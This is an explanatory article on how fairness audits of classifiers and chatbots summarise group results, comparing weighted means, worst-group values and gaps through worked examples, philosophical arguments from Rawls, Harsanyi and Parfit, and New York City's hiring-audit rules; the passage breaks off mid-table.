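# Worst-group and average fairness metrics in audits of classification and generative models

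## What a fairness audit measures and how its results are summed up

A fairness audit checks whether a model serves some groups of people worse than others. The auditor picks a model, decides which groups matter, runs the model on cases from each group and compares the results. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit more broadly, as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. "Independent" means separate from the team that built the system, so an auditor may still work for the same company. External auditors, unlike internal ones, have no contract with the organisation they examine, and they often struggle to get the access they need.

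Before comparing groups, a fairness auditor has to work out what harm to look for and what standard to apply. Afterward, someone has to present the findings to people who can act on them. Because the comparison is only one part of this process, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, call it a disaggregated evaluation rather than an audit. In a disaggregated evaluation, the evaluator measures and reports performance separately for each group. Many others, including New York City, call the comparison itself an audit.

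### One classifier and one text generator

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into a few categories. Some hiring software, for example, sorts applicants into those to interview and those to reject. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that bars employers from using such tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) lists what the auditor must calculate at a minimum. For a tool that selects candidates, the main figure is the selection rate, which is the share of candidates the tool puts forward. The auditor calculates this rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest one to get its impact ratio.

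Those figures don't measure whether the tool chose well. An auditor who knew which applicants were qualified could also compute the false negative rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the tool screens out. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, the guide to an open-source software package for fairness audits, suggests that measure for job screening.

Because a text generator's output is free text, the auditor must first decide what counts as a bad answer. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, did this for Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. They collected example questions published by Amazon and used a rule-based program to rewrite them in five dialects, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made the text progressively less polished, ending with typos, and entered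 the resulting 720 prompts into the app by hand. They marked each answer for incorrectness and for unsureness, meaning a request for clarification or a statement that the information was unavailable.

The clearest failure involved the verb "to be". When a question about a specific product included the verb ("Is this jacket machine washable?"), Rufus got 6 of 108 prompts wrong, or 6%. When the verb was missing ("This jacket machine washable?"), as is common in African American and Singaporean English, it got 25 of 36 wrong, or 69%. The error rate across all 144 prompts is 22%, which doesn't reflect the rate for either phrasing. Harvey and colleagues caution that because a program wrote the dialect versions, the result is evidence of bias against text in those dialects, and that a claim about the people who speak them would need prompts written by people.

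### Base metrics, groups and subgroups

A base metric is the quantity that an auditor measures separately in each group, such as selection rate, false negative rate or the rate of incorrect answers. An auditor can measure several for one model, and their results can differ. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), which concerns bias linked to users' names, distinguishes differences in the quality of answers from differences that perpetuate harmful stereotypes. A chatbot could do well on the first and badly on the second.

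A group is any set of people, or of cases representing people, that the auditor chooses to measure together. It need not be a legal category. For example, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, varied the fluency of the English in prompts to 34 language models and found that answer quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts.

A subgroup, or intersection, consists of people who share values of two or more attributes, such as women over 65. Results for subgroups can reverse those for single attributes. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) examined a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. Its false negative rate was 0.6% for women and 1.7% for men, so women seemed to fare better. But the rate was 3.9% for Black women, compared with 1.5% for white men.

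### Four ways to sum up the same model

A reader can quickly take in six group results, but not sixty for each of a hundred candidate models. A summary measure helps by applying a rule that turns each model's list of group results into one number. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, call such a rule a meta-metric.

An auditor tests a hypothetical classifier, Model P, on 10,000 people, each of whom belongs to exactly one of six groups. The base metric is the error rate.

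| Group | People tested | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 160 | 4% |
| B | 3,600 | 180 | 5% |
| C | 1,200 | 96 | 8% |
| D | 900 | 81 | 9% |
| E | 200 | 26 | 13% |
| F | 100 | 18 | 18% |

The weighted mean counts each group by its size. That is the same as ignoring the groups and dividing all errors by all people: 561 / 10,000, or 5.6%. The unweighted mean counts each group once, whatever its size:

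$$\frac{4+5+8+9+13+18}{6} = 9.5\%$$

The worst-group value is the result for the group that fares worst, here 18% for group F. The gap is the difference between the best and worst group results, here 18 − 4 = 14 percentage points. Other summaries include ratios and variances, but with these four alone, an auditor could honestly report 5.6%, 9.5%, 18% or 14 points as the main result.

The worst value is the highest for an error rate and the lowest for accuracy. "Gap" can mean the difference between the worst subgroup and either the overall figure or the best subgroup. *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face-analysis models, uses the overall figure. For one model on one set of photographs, it reports 92.34% accuracy overall and 65.91% in the worst subgroup, a gap of 26.43 points. Measured from the best subgroup, the gap would be at least as large.

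### Why group F barely moves the weighted mean

Suppose Model P's error rate in F doubles, from 18% to 36%. That adds 18 errors among 10,000 people, so the weighted mean rises by 0.18 points, from 5.61% to 5.79%. For any group, the change in the weighted mean is the change in the group's rate times its share of the people tested, and F's share is 1%. An increase in A's error rate from 4% to 4.45% would have the same effect on the weighted mean. Doubling F's rate would raise the unweighted mean by 3 points, and the worst-group value and the gap by 18 points each.

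Barocas and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a system that is right about all 90 people in one group and wrong about all 10 in another has an overall accuracy of 90%.

The weights also depend on whom the auditor tested. If the auditor of Model P had recruited 1,000 people from F instead of 100, to estimate that group's error rate more precisely, and had again found 18% errors, the pooled error rate would have been 6.6%, even though the model was the same. An auditor who deliberately over-recruits small groups therefore has to take the weights from the population that the model serves.

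Rules about which groups to include can matter even more. New York City lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Under that rule, an audit of Model P could leave out group F but not group E, which makes up exactly 2%. Without F, the worst-group value falls from 18% to 13% and the gap from 14 points to 9, but the weighted mean hardly changes, at 5.5%.

### The level of service and the gap between groups

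The worst-group value and the gap both involve F but measure different things. The worst-group value measures how good or bad the service is for the group that gets the worst of it. The gap compares groups, so it can change even when the service for that group stays the same. Fairlearn recommends summarizing disparities with differences or ratios, and also using the worst group's performance when the goal is to guarantee everyone a minimum quality of service.

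If the developer of Model P degraded it until groups A to E all had an error rate of 13%, the gap would shrink from 14 points to 5, even though F's rate would still be 18% and nearly everyone else would be worse off. This is called levelling down. The gap can also widen when both groups improve. If A's rate fell from 4% to 1% and F's from 18% to 16%, with the other groups unchanged, the gap would grow to 15 points.

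You can't tell from either number which group it comes from. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, points out that two audits can report the same worst-group accuracy when different groups have the lowest accuracy. If the figure stays at 18% from one year to the next, F's result may be unchanged, or F may have improved and E may now be the worst-performing group.

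### True rates and estimates

An auditor measures error rates on a sample, although the percentages so far have been treated as the true rates for each group. The true error rate in F is the rate the auditor would find by testing everyone in F whom the model might serve. The 100 people tested give an estimate of it, and another 100 might have produced 14 errors or 22. Lum and colleagues write $\mu_k$ for the true performance in group $k$ and $Y_k$ for the observed performance.

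The standard error is the typical distance between the two that chance in sampling produces. If each person in a group has the same probability $p$ of receiving an error, independently of the others, then the standard error of an observed rate among $n$ people is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true rate $p$ is unknown, so auditors use the observed rate instead. For F this gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.18 \times 0.82 / 100}$, or 3.8 percentage points. The standard error is 2.4 points for E and 0.3 for A. As a rule of thumb, an estimate falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so F's result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 26%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many people.

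By the same formula, the standard error of Model P's overall error rate is 0.23 points. Doubling F's error rate would move the overall rate by only 0.18 points, so someone who compared only the overall rates from one audit to the next could not distinguish that change from sampling noise. The worst-group value would show the change at once, but it is noisy because it is based only on F's hundred people. It is also subject to the winner's curse, which the formula doesn't account for. An auditor who reports the most extreme of several noisy results tends to exaggerate.

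In the standard error formula, $n$ must count only the cases that the base metric is about. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation system, tests false positive rates only on items that are truly safe, because using a subgroup's full count would overstate the evidence. If only 20 of the 100 people in F were qualified applicants, a false negative rate of 20% among them would have a standard error of 9 percentage points.

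The standard error formula also breaks down in very small groups. Zero errors among ten people gives a standard error of zero, even though ten people are too few to show that the true error rate is zero. Tomar drops any group with fewer than 25 test cases, which avoids this problem but leaves no results for the people in those groups.

A small sample can be enough when the difference is large. In the Rufus audit the difference was 64 points, and the standard errors were about 8 points for prompts without "to be" and 2 points for prompts with it. Many of the prompts reworded the same questions, so the errors were probably not independent and the real uncertainty is somewhat larger, but it would have to be several times larger to put the finding in doubt.

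### Where worst-group reporting came from

The practice of reporting the worst group's result comes from two lines of work. One is the breakdown of results by group, which US drug regulators require for clinical trials. Researchers have broken down face-recognition results this way since the early 2000s, as Barocas and colleagues recount, and the practice became widely known through Gender Shades, a study of commercial gender classifiers. The other line comes from machine learning, where researchers worried about models that do well on average but fail on rare kinds of case. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The model reached 97.3% accuracy on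 average but 60.0% in the worst combination of bird and background. They then trained for the worst group by minimising the largest of the groups' average losses (a loss is a numerical penalty for error). With strong safeguards against overfitting, this raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. Ghosh and colleagues applied a worst-case comparison to subgroups of people, taking the ratio of the lowest to the highest subgroup result. They cited the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. His principle fits the ratio only loosely, because it concerns how well the worst-off fare, whereas a ratio, like a gap, also improves when the best-off do worse.

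## Deciding whether the worst-off group should be the headline

If the auditor of Model P can publish only one headline figure, three arguments favor 18% over 5.6%, and each can fail while the others hold. The first is based on justice, the second on a mathematical guarantee about what happens when the groups appear in different proportions, and the third on harms that an average can hide.

### Rawls's principle and one model's errors

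In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls denies that greater total advantages for many people can make up for the sacrifices of a few. He imagines people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their talents or position. He argues that they would adopt the difference principle, which judges each set of institutions by how its least advantaged members fare.

Machine-learning researchers often borrow from Rawls when they define fairness. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) define fairness as the highest possible worst-group accuracy and call this Rawls's max-min criterion. In *Rawlsian AI fairness loopholes*, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) say that AI researchers and developers have uniformly adopted a definition of this kind, and argue that it has serious loopholes.

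Rawls applied his idea of fairness to the basic structure of society, which an essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) lists as the constitution, the judiciary, property law, the economy and the family. Although that list doesn't include classifiers or shopping chatbots, Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues that AI increasingly shapes how basic institutions work, so norms of justice, including special attention to the worst-off, apply to it there. His argument is plausible for a system that decides who gets welfare benefits, but much less so for a shopping chatbot.

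The group with the highest error rate may not be the worst-off group in Rawls's sense, because he measured advantage by goods such as income and wealth. A hiring tool, for example, could make most of its mistakes on well-paid executives with unusual careers. But a group's error rate is an average over the group, which does fit Rawls's approach. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), he cared about the average or total benefit to the least advantaged group, not about the single worst-off person.

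Applying the principle to each model separately can also leave every group worse off overall. Suppose everyone in groups X and Y faces both a hiring tool and a credit tool, and an error in either does the same harm. Each developer can choose a design with a 10% error rate for both groups. The alternative hiring tool has error rates of 11% for X and 2% for Y, and the alternative credit tool has 2% for X and 11% for Y. Developers who look only at the worst-off group will both pick the 10% design, so each person can expect 0.20 errors across the two tools. With the two alternatives, each person could expect 0.13. Franke (2024) named this problem in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*. A published response, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), agrees that applying the principle locally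 is not enough to make society fair.

One part of Rawls's case does carry over well. In his later work he defended the difference principle by reciprocity, the idea that everyone should gain relative to some starting point. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, notes that Rawls's starting point was an equal division of income and wealth. This argument has an exact counterpart for error rates. Suppose a model gives every group the same error rate, say 20%. Among models of the same kind, the one with the lowest worst-group error has an error of at most 20% for its worst group, because the equal-error model was one of the options. Every group therefore does at least as well as it would under equal errors. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, use this result to argue for minimising the worst group's error instead of equalising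 errors.

Rawls is therefore more useful for choosing between a worst-group value and a gap than for choosing between a worst-group value and an average. Auditors who call their headline "Rawlsian" still have to explain why justice concerns this model and this group in particular.

### A guarantee for any mix of groups

The second argument needs no moral theory. Let $e_k$ be the true error rate in group $k$ and $w_k$ the share of users who belong to it, so that the shares are never negative and add up to 1. Then

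$$\sum_k w_k e_k \;\le\; \sum_k w_k \max_j e_j \;=\; \max_j e_j$$

The average error can't exceed the worst group's error, whatever the mix of groups. If a customer deploys Model P in a town where half the users belong to F and half to A, the average error will be 11%, almost twice the 5.6% in the audit but still below 18%. The average would reach 18% only if every user belonged to F. The same bound holds for a false negative rate, with $w_k$ as each group's share of the qualified applicants.

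The bound depends on the error rate within each group staying fixed. Suppose F contains 80 recent graduates and 20 career changers, and Model P made 8 errors on the graduates and 10 on the career changers. Those error rates, 10% and 50%, combine to give the 18% in the audit. If career changers make up half of F in the new town, F's rate is 30%, and the bound no longer holds. It can also fail if users write differently, the model changes, or people arrive from an untested group. The bound applies to true rates, whereas the audit gives only a rough estimate of F's.

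Engineers began to train models for the worst group because of this guarantee. Distributionally robust training minimises a model's loss under the least favourable of several possible populations. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues explain that when those populations are all the mixtures of a fixed list of groups, the least favourable one always consists of a single group. It is therefore enough to minimise the largest group loss, and Sagawa and colleagues did this with the waterbirds.

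Diana and colleagues give a procedure for minimizing the worst-group error, a goal known as min-max or minimax fairness, and credit the idea to earlier work by Martinez and colleagues. The procedure starts by weighting each group by its size and training the model with the lowest weighted error. It then increases the weight of every group, more steeply for those with high errors, and trains again. The final model picks at random among all the trained models. With six groups, about 9,000 rounds guarantee a worst-group error within one percentage point of the best possible, if each round finds the exact best model. No efficient method can guarantee that for most classifiers, so developers rely on approximations.

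*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of guarantee to groups absent from the data, but only if the observed groups approximate them well. An auditor who has tested six groups can't promise anything about a seventh that resembles none of them.

### Harm that an average can hide

An average can improve while a small group gets worse. Suppose the developer releases Update 1, which lowers A's error rate from 4% to 3% and raises F's from 18% to 30%. Because A has 40 fewer errors and F has only 12 more, the weighted mean falls from 5.6% to 5.3%, even though the worst-group error rate rises by 12 percentage points. With 100 people from F in each audit, that rise is about two standard errors, which is reason to investigate but not yet proof of harm.

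This argument supports looking at F, but not only at F. If D's rate rose from 9% to 17%, 72 more people in the test would receive wrong decisions, but the worst-group value would stay at 18%. The weighted mean would rise by 0.7 points. An auditor mainly worried about hidden harm should therefore publish all six rates and choose the headline on other grounds.

### Harsanyi's case for averages

The economist John Harsanyi accepted Rawls's thought experiment but drew the opposite conclusion. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) objects to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, someone with a dull job offer in New York and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse Chicago because the plane might crash, however unlikely that was. Harsanyi argued that a rational person behind the veil would assume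 an equal chance of being anyone in the society and choose the arrangement with the highest average well-being. For Model P, a person with an equal chance of being any of the 10,000 people tested has a 5.6% chance of an error, which is the weighted mean. Harsanyi's argument therefore supports using the weighted mean, as long as an error harms everyone equally.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, answered that his principle of fair distribution and the rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things", and that he could defend the first without the second. The Chicago example is therefore no longer a strong objection to his principle. Philosophers still disagree about what people would choose behind the veil. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, defend the difference principle against a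 recent argument that people behind the veil would reject it.

Harsanyi's other examples are about distribution, and they are harder to answer. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one of them. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would live only a few months longer with treatment. The difference principle favours the second patient, who is worse off. Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi called this a "singularly inept defense", since a health service faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of people.

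Citing Rawls in an audit is a problem whether he or Harsanyi is right about scale. If Rawls is right, his principle probably doesn't apply to most single models. If Harsanyi is right, it does apply to them, but so do the counterexamples. Suppose Update 2 to Model P lowers F's error rate from 18% to 17% and raises A's from 4% to 8%. The worst-group value improves, even though one person in the test gains and 160 lose.

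Few auditors would recommend Update 2, and I don't think defenders of the worst-group value should either. But Harsanyi's argument has a weak point when applied to audits, which is its assumption about how much harm errors do. If a wrongful rejection does little harm to people in A, who have other offers, but great harm to people in F, who don't, then average error is a poor measure of average harm. Harsanyi himself accepted maximin as a useful approximation in practice, because it depends less on detailed comparisons of different people's gains and losses.

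### Extra weight for people who are worse off

Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991) describes a position between these two. The lecture begins with an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The parent can move to a city where the second child can get treatment, or to a suburb that suits the first. Parfit sets the healthy child's well-being at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30, but the city is better for the worse-off child.

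On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is, but not infinitely more. In the city, the disabled child gains one unit of benefit and the healthy child loses five. A parent who holds the priority view chooses the city only if a unit for the disabled child counts more than five times as much as a unit for the healthy child. A parent who follows maximin chooses the city whatever the ratio of loss to gain, and a utilitarian parent chooses the suburb because the total benefit is greater there.

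An auditor can build a summary on this pattern by squaring each group's error rate, averaging the squares weighted by group size, and taking the square root. Each additional error then counts in proportion to its group's current error rate, so an error in F counts 4.5 times as much as one in A.

| Version | Errors in A | Errors in F | Weighted mean | Priority-weighted | Worst-group value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
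| Model P | 160 | 18 | 5.6% | 6.1% | 18% |
| Update 1 | 120 | 30 | 5.3% | 6.3% | 30% |
| Update 2 | 320 | 17 | 7.2% | 7.5% | 17% |

Update 1 is the best version by the weighted mean, Update 2 by the worst-group value, and the unchanged Model P by the priority-weighted figure. The drawback of the priority-weighted figure is that its weights can't be derived from the data. Cubing the rates would give group F more priority, and Parfit's argument doesn't determine how much priority F should get.

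Another compromise is to choose the model with the lowest overall error among those that keep every group's error below a set limit. Diana and colleagues take this approach and point out that raising the limit slightly above the lowest attainable value can sometimes reduce overall error a great deal. Choosing the limit also takes judgement, but a regulator or a hospital can debate in public how often a tool may be wrong about any group.

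### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer first reclassifies some borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually further changes would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap remains. The developer can still close it by reclassifying borderline white patients as low risk, but this leaves more white patients untreated and doesn't help any Black patients.

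This can happen unintentionally. A developer who wants equal rates and as much accuracy as possible will change the decisions the model is least sure about, because changing those reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern in the example code of two popular fairness toolkits.

Philosophers had already raised the same objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Parfit compares an outcome in which everyone's well-being is at 150 with one in which half the people are at 199 and half at 200. Someone who cared only about equality would prefer the first outcome, as would an auditor who ranked models only by the gap between groups.

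The worst-group value, by contrast, never improves when a better-off group gets worse, so a developer gains nothing by levelling down. But the value also doesn't worsen until another group falls below the worst one. Even if error rates in groups A to E all rose to 18%, adding 1,239 errors in the test, the worst-group value would not change. To address this, *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) proposes choosing, among models with the same worst-group error, the one with the lowest error in the second-worst group, and so on up the list. The weighted mean also works as a tie-breaker.

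When a change harms every group, the worst-group value gets worse, but the gap between groups may shrink. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods for computer vision narrowed gaps in recall (the share of true cases found) by lowering average recall in every group.

A worst-group headline can also be gamed when it covers only one kind of error. A hiring tool that recommends every applicant has a false negative rate of zero in every group, but it is useless because it screens no one out. An auditor who leads with the worst group's false negative rate needs to report the false positive rates beside it.

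Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be right when a privileged group holds a scarce resource, as when men's college sports take most of the budget. They also accept it as a form of protest, as when officials in Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing any marriage licences until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. Neither reason applies to missed cancers. They propose instead a minimum rate for every group, such as a minimum recall, which developers cannot meet by harming another group. They see no problem in using a gap between groups as a warning sign, but object to choosing models by it.

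A narrower gap can also come from real gains. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) discusses a loan model whose designers cut the difference in approval rates from 17.4% to 1.46%, while approvals for Black applicants rose by 165%. Individual applicants were worse off, but Black applicants as a group received substantially more financing. The size of the gap doesn't show whether that was an improvement, because the answer depends on whether one gives more weight to the group's total financing or to the typical applicant's position.

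### Groups that are harder to predict

Perhaps F's error rate is 18% because no model could do much better. Any hiring tool has less information about people with short or unusual work histories. A developer who trains for worst-group performance may then put all the effort into F, barely reduce its error rate and neglect the other groups.

Mo and colleagues propose comparing each group with what is attainable for it. They define a model's regret in group $k$ as

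$$R_k(\theta) = \text{Risk}_k(\theta) - \min_{\beta} \text{Risk}_k(\beta)$$

Here $\text{Risk}_k(\theta)$ is the average loss of model $\theta$ in group $k$, and the second term is the lowest average loss that any model of the same type could reach in that group. Suppose the best attainable error rate is 16% in F and 5% in E. Then Model P's regret is 2 points in F and 8 points in E. Model P performs worst in F but has the most room for improvement in E.

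In linear regression, a group's risk is exactly the sum of two parts. One depends on how far the model's coefficients are from the best ones for that group, and the other is scatter that no linear model can remove. Regret includes only the first part. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) makes a similar argument about medical studies run at several sites, where training for the worst site can lead a model to overfit to a few noisy sites.

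Regret is useful to developers but risky as a headline figure for the public, because the best attainable rate depends on the data the developer chose to collect. Mittelstadt and colleagues list reasons why a medical model might do badly for Black patients, including poorer records and devices that overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. Each of these problems raises the best attainable error and so lowers regret, even though someone could fix it. In F, 18 people still received wrong decisions, and a small regret means only that this type of model can't do much better with these data.

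Regret is also hard to estimate for small groups. A model fitted to 100 people will usually have a lower error on those people than on others, which makes the attainable error seem too low and the regret too high. An auditor needs separate test data for the comparison, and F has little data to set aside.

### The worst group depends on where the lines are

If the auditor had merged E and F, Model P's worst-group value would have been 44 errors in 300 people, or 14.7%. If the auditor had split F into recent graduates and career changers, the worst-group value would have been 50%. The weighted mean is 5.6% in every case.

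Splitting a group can never lower the worst-group error rate, because the group's rate is an average of the rates in its parts, so at least one part has a rate at least as high as the whole group's. Merging groups can never raise the worst-group rate, so a company can get a better headline by using broader categories. If every person is a separate group, a single error makes the worst-group error rate 100%. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) shows something similar for search engines, where 83% of the entries in a 2021 evaluation tied when ranked by their worst-case score.

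The worst-group value is still meaningful, but it applies only to a particular list of groups. Two audits are comparable only if they use the same list, and the auditor should fix that list before seeing the results. The weighted mean avoids this problem only because it contains no information about groups.

### Which headline suits which decision

Leading with the worst-group value makes the most sense when people can't avoid the system and errors do serious harm. A welfare agency or a hospital should be able to state how badly its tool performs for the worst-off group it has tested, and compare that with a limit it set in advance. The worst-group value also suits a company that sells one model to many customers. The company doesn't know each customer's mix of users, but average performance can't be worse than the worst-group value for any mix of the tested groups.

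The weighted mean is the better headline for choosing between two versions of a tool when the auditor knows the population, errors harm everyone about equally, and every group is already within an acceptable limit. Under these conditions, choosing by the worst group's result means accepting trades like Update 2. For a film recommender, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds, it is reasonable to minimise the total number of errors.

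Some decisions require comparing groups. An employer in New York City has to publish impact ratios because the question is whether the tool selects some groups less often than others, and one group's rate isn't enough to tell. The auditor should print the group rates next to the ratio, so that readers can see whether an improvement came from helping one group or harming another. A developer deciding where to spend next year's budget should instead look first at regret and at the cost of collecting better data for the groups where even the best attainable model does badly.

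## Choosing the groups and searching for unnamed ones

Auditors choosing which groups to compare have to decide whether to combine attributes such as race and sex, how finely to divide each one, and how many people a group needs before its result is worth comparing. New York City has made these decisions for auditors of hiring tools, and the audits employers have published since 2023 show some of the consequences. Even a careful list can miss a group that nobody thought to name, and researchers have developed several ways to search for such groups.

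### Race and sex, separately and together

Suppose a hiring tool screens 400 applicants, 100 from each combination of two races and two sexes, and selects half of them.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Rate for the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 50% |
| Rate for the sex | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A tool can select Black women and white men less than half as often as everyone else, yet show no difference when an auditor compares men with women or Black with white applicants. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this pattern fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They give the extreme example of a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else.

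The single-attribute results don't limit how large the gap between the four groups can be. If the groups are equal in size, both comparisons show no gap whenever Black men have the same rate as white women, and Black women the same rate as white men. Those two rates could be 50% and 50%, 70% and 30%, or 100% and 0%, and the row and column totals in the table would be the same.

A perfect checkerboard is unlikely to arise by accident, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data. The bar exam model was a milder case. Its false negative rate was lower for women than for men, but higher for Black women than for white men. An auditor who has both attributes on file therefore has little reason to check them only one at a time, although combining them leaves fewer people in each group.

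### Why finer groups give a higher worst-group error

Every attribute that the auditor adds splits the groups already on the list, and splitting can never lower the true worst-group error rate. The proof applies the bound for any mix of groups to the parts of a single group. If part $i$ holds a share $w_i$ of the group's people and has error rate $e_i$, then the whole group's rate is

$$e = \sum_i w_i e_i \;\le\; \sum_i w_i \max_j e_j = \max_j e_j$$

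Splitting the worst group raises the worst-group value unless all the parts have equal rates. If the auditor splits a different group, the value still can't fall, because the old worst group remains on the list.

By the same argument, splitting a group never worsens the best group's result. Finer groups therefore never narrow the gap or raise the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest.

*The Rules of the City of New York* gives auditors a worked example with about 2,600 invented applicants, in which the lowest ratio falls as the groups get narrower. It is 0.98 when the groups are the two sexes, 0.84 when they are seven races and ethnicities, and 0.79 when they are combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. But the 0.79 is for a group of only 17 people, Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90, and the lowest in the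 table would have been 0.81, for Black men.

Dividing people into smaller groups helps the auditor find those who fare worst, but leaves less evidence about each group. A group is worth splitting when the auditor has some reason to expect different results for its parts, as with the recent graduates and career changers in group F, and when each part has enough people to measure the difference.

### How small a group can be

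Auditors set minimum group sizes because a rate calculated from a handful of people is mostly noise. Some use a fixed count, such as Tomar's 25 test cases, while New York City uses 2% of the data.

The standard error depends on the number of people in a group, so that number is a better guide to noise than the group's share of the data. Group F has 100 people, or 1% of those tested, and a standard error of 3.8 points. If the auditor of Model P tested a million people in the same proportions, F would have 10,000 people and a standard error of 0.4 points. That would be plenty of evidence, but an auditor who excludes groups by share could still leave F out because it would still be 1% of the data.

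The share rule also fails in the other direction, by keeping very small groups in the audit. The city's second worked example has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor has to include them. Three of the four scored above the median, and their 75% rate ties for the highest in the table, the rate against which all other groups are compared.

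A more direct rule sets a limit $s$ on the standard error. The auditor then needs about $p(1-p)/s^2$ people in a group whose error rate is $p$. With a limit of 5 percentage points, the auditor needs 59 people at an error rate of 18% and at most 100, at an error rate of 50%. Group F is large enough to report under this rule.

Groups with too few examples to rank still need to appear in the audit. The auditor can report such a group's count and rate without ranking it, collect more data, or merge it with a similar group and disclose the merger. Leaving the group out without saying so is the worst choice, because readers can't tell whether it did well or was never measured.

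### The impact ratio in New York

The hiring law, Local Law 144, also covers tools that score candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the whole sample's median score. The impact ratio is again each category's rate divided by the highest category's rate.

New York City took its categories from the form on which US employers report their workforce to the federal government, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). The categories cover two sexes and seven races or ethnicities. The law also requires ratios for the 14 combinations, so an audit would catch a tool like the one with 400 applicants. That tool's ratios would be 1.00 for both sexes and both races, but 0.43 for Black women and white men.

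Readers usually judge these ratios by the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer can keep using a tool whatever the audit finds, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

The exclusion rule covers only the impact ratio. When an auditor omits that ratio for a small category, the published summary must still include the number of applicants in the category, their selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for the exclusion. Exclusions can still change the headline result. In the city's first example, three of the 14 combinations fall below 2%: Native American men, Native American women, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. Leaving them out raises the lowest ratio from 0.789 to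 0.806, which puts the tool above the four-fifths threshold.

### Who drops out

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024), two auditors at the firm Eticas, compared the 2% threshold with the 2020 census in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Six of the city's 14 required combinations each make up less than 2% of the population: men and women who are Native American or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, or of two or more races. Together they include about 253,000 New Yorkers. The auditors want the city to abolish the rule because these may be the people most exposed to algorithmic bias.

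The census figures also show a conflict between the law's requirement to divide racial groups by sex and its rule allowing auditors to exclude small groups. People of two or more races make up 3.4% of the city, enough to require a ratio. Once the auditor divides them by sex, the women make up 1.8% of the city and the men 1.6%, and the auditor may exclude both groups.

Something close to this appears in an audit that the accounting firm PwC (2026) published. An outside auditor completed it in May 2026, using past applications because PwC had not yet deployed the tool. (PwC does not concede that the law covers the tool.)

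| Race or ethnicity | Men: applications | Men: selected | Women: applications | Women: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 16,204 | 86.6% | 8,201 | 85.2% |
| Two or more races | 2,520 | 86.4% | no row | no row |
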